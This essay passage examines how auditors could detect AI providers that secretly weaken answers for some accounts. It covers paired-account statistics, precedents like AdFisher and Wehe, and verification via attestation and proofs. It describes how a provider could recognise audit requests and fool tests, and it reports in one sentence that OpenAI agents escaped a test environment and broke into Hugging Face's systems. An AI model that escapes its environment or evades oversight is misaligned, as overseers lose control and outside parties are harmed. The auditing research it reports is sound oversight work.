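Zhang and colleagues use a method that lets an auditor stop early when the difference is large. In a version adapted to accounts, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and, before each pair of requests, bets part of the money that the ordinary account will get the better answer. If the provider treats both accounts alike, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the results after every pair and stop if the gambler reaches $20. A gambler who always bets half the money would get there after eight wins in a row. With an ordinary test, checking this often and stopping at the first significant result would produce far too many false alarms.

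Finding an affected account can be harder than testing it. If a provider degrades 0.1% of accounts, an auditor who draws 1,000 accounts at random has a 63% chance of including at least one affected account (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The auditor would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance. A rate of 0.1% is realistic, since Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

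A test with 80% power would miss an affected account one time in five, so an auditor who samples 1,000 accounts has about a 55% chance of detecting at least one. Around 50 unaffected accounts would also look suspicious by chance, and the auditor would have to retest them. The first round alone would require 290,000 tasks, costing $14,500 at 5 cents each. Even then, the audit couldn't detect the degradation if its tasks were about cooking and the provider degraded only answers about training pipelines.

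Auditors have to reproduce whatever triggers the worse treatment. They will learn more from five accounts that look to the provider like a rival laboratory's, used to ask the questions a rival would ask, than from thousands of random accounts.

### Fake profiles, grocery carts and recorded videos

Researchers have run similar audits of other services for years. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a tool called AdFisher to create 1,000 simulated web users, each with a fresh browser. They told Google that a randomly chosen half were men and the other half were women. All of them visited 100 employment websites and then a news site, where AdFisher recorded the advertisements.

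The simulated men saw advertisements for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 1,852 times, and the women saw them 318 times. The users ran in batches of ten, and the analysis compared only users in the same batch, so changes in the advertisements over time couldn't create a difference. A difference this clear would almost never arise by chance. But none of the researchers' four other experiments on gender found a significant difference. One was a repeat two months later, when the same advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to men, so even a correct finding can be out of date within weeks.

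AdFisher doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which advertisements to count, which would make its method especially useful for auditing AI models. A program learned from 900 of the users how the two groups' advertisements differed, then predicted the group of each of the remaining 100. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An auditor who doesn't know how a provider weakens its answers could train a program on answers from both kinds of account, then check whether it can tell which kind new answers came from. This could detect a change in style that leaves the pass rate the same, though the auditor would still have to show that the change makes the answers worse.

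Audits of personalised pricing often use real customers. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities added the same groceries to their Instacart carts at the same time, without buying them. About 74% of the items had more than one price. Within weeks, Instacart ended the pricing programme, which it said was meant to help shops learn what customers would pay (Fortune, 2025).

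These shoppers used their own accounts and histories, which an auditor would find hard to fake. But prices are easier to compare than answers. If two people see different prices for the same eggs at the same moment, the shop has treated them differently. Different answers from a model don't prove this, because a model can answer the same person's question differently each time. The shopping test also didn't vary any suspected trigger, so it could show that prices differed but not why a particular shopper saw a higher price.

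The closest precedent may be Wehe, a phone app that tests whether internet carriers slow down particular services. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works. The app replays recorded traffic, such as a YouTube video, between the phone and the researchers' server, then replays it with every 0 changed to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. The size and timing stay the same, but the carrier's equipment no longer recognises the traffic as YouTube. If the original is consistently slower, the carrier is probably slowing YouTube down.

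Poor reception can skew a single test, so the researchers pooled all tests of the same service on the same carrier. With enough tests, poor reception should affect both versions about equally. From 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users, they identified throttling by 30 internet providers in seven countries, mostly of video on mobile networks. They also bought SIM cards from the four largest American carriers and got consistent results in their laboratory. The plans they bought disclosed a general policy, in terms like "video optimized streaming", but didn't name the video services affected, so customers still needed Wehe to find out whether the policy applied to what they were watching.

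One of Wehe's results shows how easily auditors can miss differential treatment if they test only from their own accounts. Volunteers' tests showed that Sprint was slowing Skype calls, almost only on Android phones, though Sprint denied singling out Skype. Wehe reports that the researchers couldn't reproduce the slowdown on a Sprint plan they had bought themselves, perhaps because it affected only certain plans.

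Wehe's back-to-back comparisons and pooled results would work for AI models too, but its disguise, which reverses the bits of the traffic, would not. A carrier can deliver scrambled traffic without interpreting it, but a model needs a readable question. Rewriting the question as a story about cooks and pans is a much less exact disguise, so the auditor has to check that the story is as difficult as the original.

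### A phrase that made code less secure

Audits of AI models have mostly varied the prompt rather than the account. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, for instance that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, making 30,250 requests in all. Another model then scored the code for security.

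Without any such phrase, 19% of the programs had security flaws. With the phrase about Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%".

The total of 30,250 programs makes that comparison look stronger than it is. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, about 48 of those were flawed. A gap of 20 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so a few of the 120 phrases would probably show one that large by chance alone. The five attempts at each task also tend to resemble one another, which weakens the evidence further. CrowdStrike's significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong are more convincing, because the Chinese government treats all three subjects as sensitive and chance would be unlikely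 to produce that pattern.

The scoring model is another possible source of error. It identified flawed code correctly in 91% of the 85 programs that a person also checked. If its mistakes were equally common for every phrase, they would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was. If it marked code more harshly when its input included the word "Tibet", it could have created part of the gap. Hiding the phrases from the scoring model would prevent this, but CrowdStrike's post doesn't say whether they were hidden.

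CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers couldn't have altered the answers. This is therefore a trained-in flaw rather than covert differential treatment. But a programmer in Tibet who truthfully describes her employer still gets less secure code and no warning.

The experiment can show that the phrase changes the code but not why, because a deliberate instruction could produce the same numbers as an accidental effect of training. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which could have accidentally affected its programming. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question.

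Other audits have the same limit. Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google or an advertiser had caused the difference in job advertisements. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) sent 20 pairs of questions to each of 15 AI services and found signs that seven of them gave longer answers than necessary, which raises the bill. It says these signs are not conclusive evidence that any provider lengthened answers deliberately. If a paired-account audit found that Ines gets worse answers than her friend, she would have good reason to demand an explanation, but the cause might still be a bug.

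### The audit nobody seems to have run

No audit published in 2026 appears to have set up accounts with an AI provider that differed only in suspected triggers and compared the answers they received. The closest is a side check by Wang and colleagues of whether their choice of accounts had affected their main results. They asked 200 questions about social stereotypes three times from each of three accounts with the same subscription.

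| Model | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The largest, for ChatGPT, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the roughly 600 answers per account are treated as independent, the check had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about six percentage points between two Claude accounts, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

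This is a useful measurement of the noise floor, but it isn't evidence that providers treat all customers alike. The researchers made the accounts as similar as possible, so a provider had no obvious reason to distinguish between them. Questions about stereotypes also wouldn't trigger a safeguard against frontier AI development.

### Why it is difficult

The statistical methods needed are decades old, and a small audit would cost less than a restaurant meal. Creating the accounts is harder. Wang and colleagues warn that providers' terms may forbid people to control a chat app with software, even for research. Whether the law protects an auditor who breaks such terms is a separate question. Wang's team asked at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. At that pace, one account could finish 290 tasks in about six hours, but 25,600 tasks would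 take three weeks of running continuously.

Test accounts also have to pass as real users. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 100 paid internet connections so that its simulated users appeared to be in American homes. Early versions ran into bans and failed address checks, but the final setup lost only one account. An auditor imitating Ines might also need a university address and a student card.

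A paired-account audit can also look like distillation, because it sends near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. If the provider flagged the accounts on both sides and weakened all their answers, the auditor would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the provider wasn't weakening anyone's answers. Sending fewer requests, spreading them out and mixing them with ordinary work would reduce this risk but make the audit take longer.

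A user's history is the hardest thing for an auditor to fake. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses a language model to play simulated people, each with an age, a city, an education and one of nine political outlooks. An auditor could have such an agent ask about training pipelines for a month, but the agent couldn't create a five-year-old account, a long payment record or a colleague who once broke the rules on the same university subscription.

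Simulated histories don't reproduce real users' results very well either. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users to enter 13 prompts in their own accounts. Answers to a request for five companies included Tesla 35% of the time for real users, compared with 93% through the API. When the researchers tried to imitate real accounts, adding strangers' old conversations to the prompt produced less varied answers than real accounts did, while adding a short invented profile often produced more varied ones.

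This variety is also a problem for an audit that uses real accounts. Many chat apps adapt to what they remember about a user, so two people can get different answers even if nobody has weakened either one. Volunteers could switch off memory before the test, but that might also switch off the unequal treatment the auditor is looking for. Tasks with one correct answer help, because personal taste should matter much less to whether a program runs.

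### How volunteers could help

People who already have the right accounts could run a standard set of tasks, as Wehe's users do. The tests would then use accounts with their owners' real histories, and nobody would have to reveal private conversations. But volunteers won't answer 290 questions each. Wang and colleagues used only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys. Wehe's designers first planned three pairs of tests for each service, but this took 16 minutes and users disliked it, so the app now runs a second pair only if the first shows a difference.

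If each volunteer completes 13 tasks, 23 volunteers can supply 290 answers. An auditor could therefore compare 23 people who train models with 23 similar people who don't and have a fair chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. To detect a fall to 79%, the auditor would need almost 2,000 people in each group. Both group sizes are minimums, because answers from the same account aren't fully independent. The groups would also differ in other ways, since the auditor can't randomly assign people to train models for a living. An auditor who found a difference would need to follow up with new accounts assigned at random.

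Volunteers could also donate logs of their requests and the answers they received, which are most useful for finding what triggers worse treatment. If Ines and twenty others who complain about bad answers all attached a certain kind of file, and satisfied users with similar work didn't, that kind of file may be the trigger. The auditor can then resend Ines's original request from her account and from several new accounts, in random order, and grade the answers blind. The screenshots and stories from the dispute of November 2026 were not enough to do this. Logs saved before a suspected change would also provide the earlier answers that customers of a closed model usually lack.

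People who think they have had bad answers are more likely to donate their logs. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate how many users a provider treats worse, but affected users are easier to find among the donors. Suppose 0.1% of accounts are affected and their owners are 20 times as likely to volunteer as everyone else. About 2% of volunteers would then be affected, so 150 volunteers would give a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. With randomly chosen accounts, the same chance would require 3,000. This advantage only exists if affected users suspect something, which well-executed covert degradation is meant to prevent.

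Donated logs can contain an employer's code, other people's personal details and passwords pasted by mistake. Wehe offers a partial model for handling such data. It asks for consent before collecting anything, stores only part of each internet address, rounds locations to about ten kilometres and deletes data on request. But conversations are much harder to anonymize than download speeds. Ines might donate her training script after removing her name and her university's, but a company developing an unreleased product probably wouldn't donate anything.

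A log is also easy to forge. An angry customer could edit an answer to make it worse, and a provider's ally could submit dozens of logs with excellent answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a similar risk, in which several auditors pool their results and one secretly works with the provider. Its method limits how much each participant can contribute per round and gives less weight to participants whose figures don't fit the others' own earlier results. That weighting could backfire when only a few accounts are affected, because an honest report from Ines would look like an outlier. If the trigger is rare, the auditor would do better to treat each unusual log as a lead and try to reproduce the result.

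## How a provider could pass a test it should fail, and what inside access adds

An auditor compares Ines's account with her friend's, finds no difference and publishes the result. The provider may treat the two alike. Or it may have recognised the auditor's requests and answered them properly, or weakened so few requests that the audit missed them.

Volkswagen passed official emissions tests for years in much the same way. The tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds, so software in the company's diesel cars could recognise them and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The scheme began to come to light when researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Cheating would be easier for an AI provider. Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from signs such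 as an unmoving steering wheel, whereas the provider knows which account sent each request, who pays for the account and what requests it sent last week.

Evaluators can also get special treatment for honest reasons. A provider may switch off its safeguards for a safety institute that wants to measure everything the model can do. The institute's results are then correct for its own account, but they don't describe the service Ines buys.

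A provider can pass the test without recognising every test request. If it recognises nine in ten and answers them at full quality, a ten-point fall in the success rate looks like a one-point fall. The auditor in the earlier example then needs about 25,600 tasks per account instead of 290, and sending that many makes the auditor easier to recognise.

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could automate this. Its software would compare each request with known benchmark questions, by exact wording or similarity of meaning, then send matches to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. They didn't build such a system, but a test that reuses published questions couldn't detect it. A provider that mixes in a cheaper model's answers at random doesn't need to recognise test questions, and replacing a fifth of the answers was enough to avoid detection by the standard two-sample test.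 The text classifiers they trained to distinguish full models from quantised copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

Earlier researchers concluded that no software-based method reliably catches a determined provider. *API-TAIL* has since detected much smaller substitutions in most settings, but it too assumes that the provider doesn't recognise the test. Zhu and colleagues make recognition less likely by using ordinary-looking prompts, but these don't disguise the account that sends them.

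### Reasons that a user can't check

If Ines complains, the provider can give her a false reason. Even if it looked up her session, as Anthropic offered to do for users in November, she couldn't verify what it told her. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves a general version of this.

"Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem" describes a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that the club doesn't allow white shoes. A remote service can do this systematically. It decides using the forbidden criterion, then invents a rule that uses only permitted criteria and gives the same decision for that user. Such a rule is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules over the permitted criteria agree with any one decision. The user can't detect the lie from a single explanation, because she is in fact wearing white shoes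 and was in fact refused.

A tester can expose a false reason for a decision by finding another case where the same reason applies but the decision is different. To see how many comparisons this takes, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers and checked how often changing only personal details changed a credit decision. Swapping four details at once, including age and sex, changed it 4.25% of the time, while swapping only the field for sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs of requests in the first case and 2,555 in the second. (They describe this as 99% confidence, but the numbers fit 99.9%.) A service could block the tester for sending too many requests long before the tester finished.

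The proof covers services that always give the same decision for the same input. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a single contradictory pair would prove nothing about Ines's provider. She would need a full paired-account audit.

### What queries can still guarantee

Research on manipulation-proof auditing asks what an auditor can establish about a company that is trying to get around the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that answers honestly during the audit and may change its model afterwards, as long as the new model repeats the answers the auditor has already seen. An audit is manipulation-proof if

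max |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

Here μ̂ is the auditor's estimate of a quantity, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and μ(h) is the true value of that quantity for a model h. The maximum is over every model the company might use that fits the recorded answers, and ε is the largest error the auditor accepts.

An accurate audit can fail this standard. Suppose a group has 200 possible applicants, and the auditor asks about 100 of them chosen at random and sees 50 approvals. The estimate of 50% is probably close. But the company could then approve all of the other 100, or none of them, which would put the true rate at 75% or 25%.

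Yan and Zhang limit this freedom by assuming that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. If the model is a simple formula, the answers to a few well-chosen questions determine many of the others, but this isn't true of large models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that when a model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats choosing at random. Their proof covers yes-or-no decisions and, like Yan and Zhang's, makes the generous assumption that the company gives its model's real answers during the audit.

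A provider that can attach a rule to any account or topic has at least as much freedom as these models, so it could answer one set of requests well and still treat the rest in any way it chose. An auditor can still learn something from requests drawn at random from those customers really send, as long as the provider can't tell which ones belong to the audit. The result would hold for customers on average at that time, and Ines would learn very little from it about her own account.

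*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the company answers honestly. The auditor knows roughly what plausible answers look like, for instance from examples with known correct answers. If the company has the same knowledge, it can always pick answers that look both fair and honest, as long as at least one fair model fits the auditor's expectations. If the auditor keeps the examples private, the company risks giving answers that contradict them. Auditors of AI models therefore have a good reason to write new tasks, though each task stays secret only until they send it.

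A company may need to falsify very few answers. If an audit asks 200 questions about each of two groups, the company can hide one percentage point of the gap between them by changing only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

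Their remedy is to hide the auditor's questions in a larger set. For example, the two sides agree on 2,000 questions, and the provider commits to its answers to all of them. The auditor then reads 400 through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that stops a database's owner from seeing which entries someone reads. Under their formula, altering about 220 answers would be enough for the provider to be 95% sure of hiding the same one-point gap. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five questions, and the provider has an 80% chance of not recognising each of them, hiding the questions raises the chance of catching a false answer from 2% to 37%. Fewer alterations might also hide the gap, so the real improvement may be smaller. The retrieval adds well under a second per question for databases of up to a gigabyte.

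This method makes it harder to fake a model's overall results, but it wouldn't expose a rule about Ines's account. The provider knows that all 2,000 questions are for an audit and can switch the rule off while it answers them.

Access to a model's internals helps auditors detect some kinds of deception. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and scored their detector on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the detector scored about 0.5 however much data it had. Access to the model's raw score raised the detector's score to 0.58 on average, and access to every internal layer raised it to about 0.69. These classifiers had only five inputs each, so we can't use the figures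 to predict how well an auditor would do with Claude. Access also mattered less for other questions, such as estimating a fairness gap, where more queries helped more than inside access.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

Verifiable inference means technical proof that an answer came from a particular model run in a particular way. One approach uses chips that run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software or model changes, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Ines's computer can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before it sends her question.

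The attestation proves that the server loaded the declared software. A server with an undeclared adapter or steering vector would produce the wrong hash. But if the declared software includes a rule that weakens answers about training pipelines, the server will still pass every check. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 chips offer. This matters when the provider being audited owns the building and so has physical access to the chips.

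The sealed area slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one H100, it reduced text output by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. The first word took 9 to 16% longer to arrive. Changing hardware could be a much bigger burden, because the method requires particular chips. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the method doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips of Google and Amazon.

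Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its devices. Anthropic published a design with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, but called it an early sketch. *EigenAI* (2026), which promotes its own verifiable service, says today's cloud AI APIs offer no cryptographic assurance that an answer came from the claimed model.

### Recomputing an answer

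A checker with the model's weights can run the same request again, but rounding differences mean that even an honest provider's answer may not match. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by having both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines every random choice during sampling. With the seed fixed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the checker calculates how far the provider's token was from winning:

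score = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T g꜀)

Here, v is the token the checker gets, c is the token the provider returned, and T is the temperature. For each token, ℓ is the model's raw score and g is the random number from the seed. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.2 for "Paris", 7.1 for "Lyon" and 4.0 for "Rome", so the checker gets "Paris". If the provider returned "Lyon", the score is 7.2 − 7.1 = 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Rome", the score is 7.2 − 4.0 = 3.2, which suggests a cause other than rounding.

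Averaged over about 300 tokens, these scores almost perfectly separated a 4-bit copy from the original model. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A hidden instruction that made Ines's answer vague should also show up, if the checker uses the prompt the provider declared. The method adds no overhead for the provider, and the checker can process a finished answer faster than the model wrote it.

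A quicker version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. However, it can't confirm that the real model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the real model over it and submit the resulting activations.

Customers of open models can already use the first version if the service lets them turn off random sampling. For a closed model, the checker needs the weights, the seed and the whole prompt, including the hidden parts. Song notes that customers never have these, so only the provider or an inspector it trusts could run the check. Even then, a declared rule for certain requests would pass.

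### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptographic proofs are meant to give customers of closed models the same assurance. In Song's system, the provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. The provider can then attach a proof to each answer showing that the computation behind it matched the commitment. Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

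At the default settings, the proof also allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every answer. Reducing both limits to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. A steering vector that changes only one layer might stay within even the 10% limit. Song mainly aims to catch providers that save money, for example by using cheaper models, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text by a provider that has already run the full computation.

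*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports much faster proofs, which take about 12 milliseconds to verify. An earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights. The newer method is faster because it replaces some cryptographic guarantees with an assumption that different models' internal values can be told apart. According to Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), existing cryptographic proofs for language models cover only the model's own computation, not the rest of the provider's pipeline. They would not cover a classifier that flags Ines or a filter that rewrites her answer.

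### A public record of every setup

Attestation is of little use if the provider can tell Ines to expect one hash and her friend to expect another. A public append-only log prevents this. The provider lists every setup before using it, and each new entry depends on a hash of the earlier ones, so the provider can't quietly remove or change an old entry. If Ines and her friend compare their latest hashes and they differ, they know the provider has shown them different lists.

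Apple promised, in a statement reproduced by ComputerBase, to publish the software for every production version of Private Cloud Compute. It also promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Outside researchers can inspect the releases on a Mac and check the public log of releases for consistency, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Anthropic's published system prompts and OpenAI's release notes are also useful, but customers can't check whether they are complete.

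Even if a log shows that everybody gets the same setup, that setup can contain an instruction to switch on an adapter whenever a request mentions distributed training. Ines can then get a worse answer than her neighbour from the same software. Researchers could look for such a rule in Apple's software because Apple publishes it. A provider that wants to keep its model secret would probably publish only hashes, which don't reveal the rules.

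The log would have to cover system prompts, adapters, classifiers and product tests as well as the model. Keeping the log would take little computing, but it could help attackers. A distiller who saw a new entry on the day their method stopped working would know that the provider had responded.

### Hiding who is asking

A provider can't single out Ines's account if it doesn't know which account sent a request. Apple calls the corresponding property of Private Cloud Compute non-targetability. According to VentureBeat's *Apple's PCC an ambitious attempt at AI privacy revolution*, this means attackers can't target specific users' data without a broad, detectable attack on the whole system. Apple designed it for privacy, but the same arrangement would make it hard to give one person worse answers.

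The device first obtains tokens that prove it may use the service but that Apple can't link to a particular user. It then sends the request through another company's relay, which hides its internet address. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) explains that Apple combines this anonymous authorisation with attestation and the public software records. Attestation and the records let outsiders check what the server does with the request.

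Hiding the sender does not prevent differential treatment based on a request's content. Ines's script would still look like model training, and the log file she attaches might contain her name. Hiding senders would also deprive the provider of the account signals it uses to find distillers, who could hide as easily as Ines could. Memory and vetted access would be harder to offer, although a token could in principle certify that its holder is a student without revealing which one.

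Apple has built the fullest version of this. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that it had extended the system to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA and Intel chips, and that non-targetability remained a core requirement. This suggests the approach can work on the kind of hardware other AI companies rent. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary APIs still link each request to a customer's account.

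### Letting inspectors read the rules

Somebody has to read a rule to find it if the provider has declared only its hash. Inspectors bound by confidentiality could examine the classifiers, the code that decides what happens to a flagged request, and the log of past decisions. They could count the affected accounts instead of inferring the number from answers. They could also estimate how many flags are mistakes from a small sample. If 79% of flagged requests were legitimate, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points. The outside audit described earlier needed 290,000 tasks for its first round alone.

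No AI provider is known to offer inspections of this kind. The closest case followed a security incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Inspectors working under the same conditions could easily miss a rule that the agreed questions didn't cover.

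Full inspections would also require inspectors skilled enough to understand the systems, and those inspectors would see customers' private conversations. A leak of the classifier rules would help attackers immediately, so a provider has a legitimate reason to limit access as well as a self-serving one.

Inspection could still let a provider keep its countermeasures secret from attackers while being accountable for them. The provider would announce its general policy and post hashes of its classifier rules and decision records in a public log. Inspectors would later read the rules, check them against the hashes and review a random sample of decisions. The provider couldn't alter the sampled records undetected, because their hashes would already be public. The inspectors would publish the error rate and say whether the rules had stayed within the announced policy. An attacker would learn little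 from this about which wording gets past the classifier.

Such a report could have shown whether Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, as the company forecast, and it could reveal whether a provider had quietly expanded a safeguard. Ines would still get the bad answer and lose her week, unless the inspectors could make the provider tell wrongly flagged users afterwards. The inspectors would also depend on complete records, since they would have nothing to sample if a component weakened answers without recording it. Attestation would help by letting them check that the servers run only the software they have read.

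## What the law requires a provider to disclose

No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI provider may secretly weaken its answers. A customer like Ines would have to argue from laws written with other products in mind. In the United States, her best comparison is a mobile phone plan.

### "Unlimited" data that slowed down

AT&T sold smartphone plans with unlimited data from 2007 to 2010 and let those customers renew afterwards. In 2011 it began slowing their connections once they had used as little as 2 gigabytes in a billing period. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued in 2014. It alleged that AT&T had throttled at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times, often cutting their speeds by 80 to 90% (FTC, 2014).

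Ad Law Access' *FTC Claims that AT&T Failed to Deliver on 'Unlimited' Data Promises* (2014) sets out the agency's two legal theories. The FTC called AT&T deceptive because the company advertised unlimited data without adequately disclosing the throttling. It called AT&T unfair because the company changed the deal while customers were under contract and charged them a fee if they left. Throttling alone was not the offence, and the agency wrote in *FTC sues AT&T for limiting "unlimited data"* that "Data throttling isn't always illegal".

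The FTC sued AT&T even though, according to Brann & Isaacson's *FTC Takes Aim at AT&T*, the company had already rewritten its customer agreements to describe the throttling more clearly. AT&T argued that the FTC had no jurisdiction over it, but lost on appeal in 2018. In 2019 it settled for $60 million in partial refunds, an average of about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the throttling had been deceptive.

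Under the settlement, AT&T may still slow customers' data, but it can't advertise the speed or amount of data without prominently disclosing any material restriction. The FTC said the disclosure can't be in fine print or behind a hyperlink. It told other businesses that, on a web page, the restriction has to appear close to the claim it qualifies. A notice on page 13 of a 319-page system card would clearly fail that standard, although the order binds only AT&T.

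### When the terms forbid the use

Under the FTC's test, a company deceives customers if it says or leaves out something likely to mislead a reasonable person and affect their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

No AI provider promises unlimited help, so a case against one would have to rest on a different promise. Anthropic may have made one in its launch post for Fable 5, which promised that users would learn of every fallback but didn't mention the hidden safeguard. Anthropic could reply that it published the missing information the same day. It could also argue that a restriction on 0.03% of traffic wouldn't affect a typical customer's decision to subscribe, whereas a 90% cut in speed for millions of people clearly would.

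The bigger difference is that AT&T's customers had only used what they paid for, whereas a rival laboratory that builds a competing model with Claude is breaking Anthropic's terms. The provider can argue that someone who breaks the terms can't reasonably expect full service. That seems a good defence of refusing the request or closing the account. It is a weaker defence of silently weakening the answers, because forbidding a use doesn't warn customers that this may happen.

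It is even weaker for false positives like Ines, who may not have broken the terms. Courts commonly interpret ambiguous terms against the company that wrote the contract.

The unfairness theory may suit Ines better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Ines can't avoid harm she doesn't know about, but the provider would argue that secrecy protects everyone from dangerous copies of its model. A court would then have to weigh the thin evidence on whether secrecy works.

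Even a clear violation might not get Ines any money. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, though many states let customers sue under their own consumer laws. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of winning refunds in court, in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, so a settlement like AT&T's would be harder to get today.

### Steering as deception

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) says that an AI company may deceive users if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations. This theory fits hidden safeguards more closely than the AT&T case does, although the FTC proposed it to address a different concern.

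According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, the FTC quotes advertising that presents AI models as tools for getting the best answer that technology and resources allow, and argues that a company breaks an implied promise if it secretly pursues another aim. Ordinary mistakes don't count as breaking that promise. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other aim, but disclosing it in the terms of service isn't enough. The more its approach would surprise users, the more visible and persistent the disclosure has to be.

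Read on its own, the theory covers silent degradation almost perfectly. The agency objects to companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" instead of the ones that users chose or had good reason to expect, in a passage that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes and criticises. Ines wants to get her training job running, so a provider that steers the answer she gets towards not helping competitors is pursuing a different objective from hers.

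But the FTC's examples are political. They include a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in factual answers, and companies that alter outputs to comply with Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The FTC's two commissioners approved the proposed policy statement on instructions from a presidential executive order. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described the target as "undisclosed ideological objectives". Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes it more broadly, as "ideological or other objectives". A policy statement also creates no new legal duties and only explains how the agency means to apply existing ones.

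The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) want the FTC to withdraw it. They argue that deciding which AI outputs are accurate would make the government an arbiter of truth, in violation of the First Amendment. They also say that every model reflects its developer's choices, so there is no "unaltered" version to use for comparison. They accept that the agency can police AI companies' marketing claims and billing practices.

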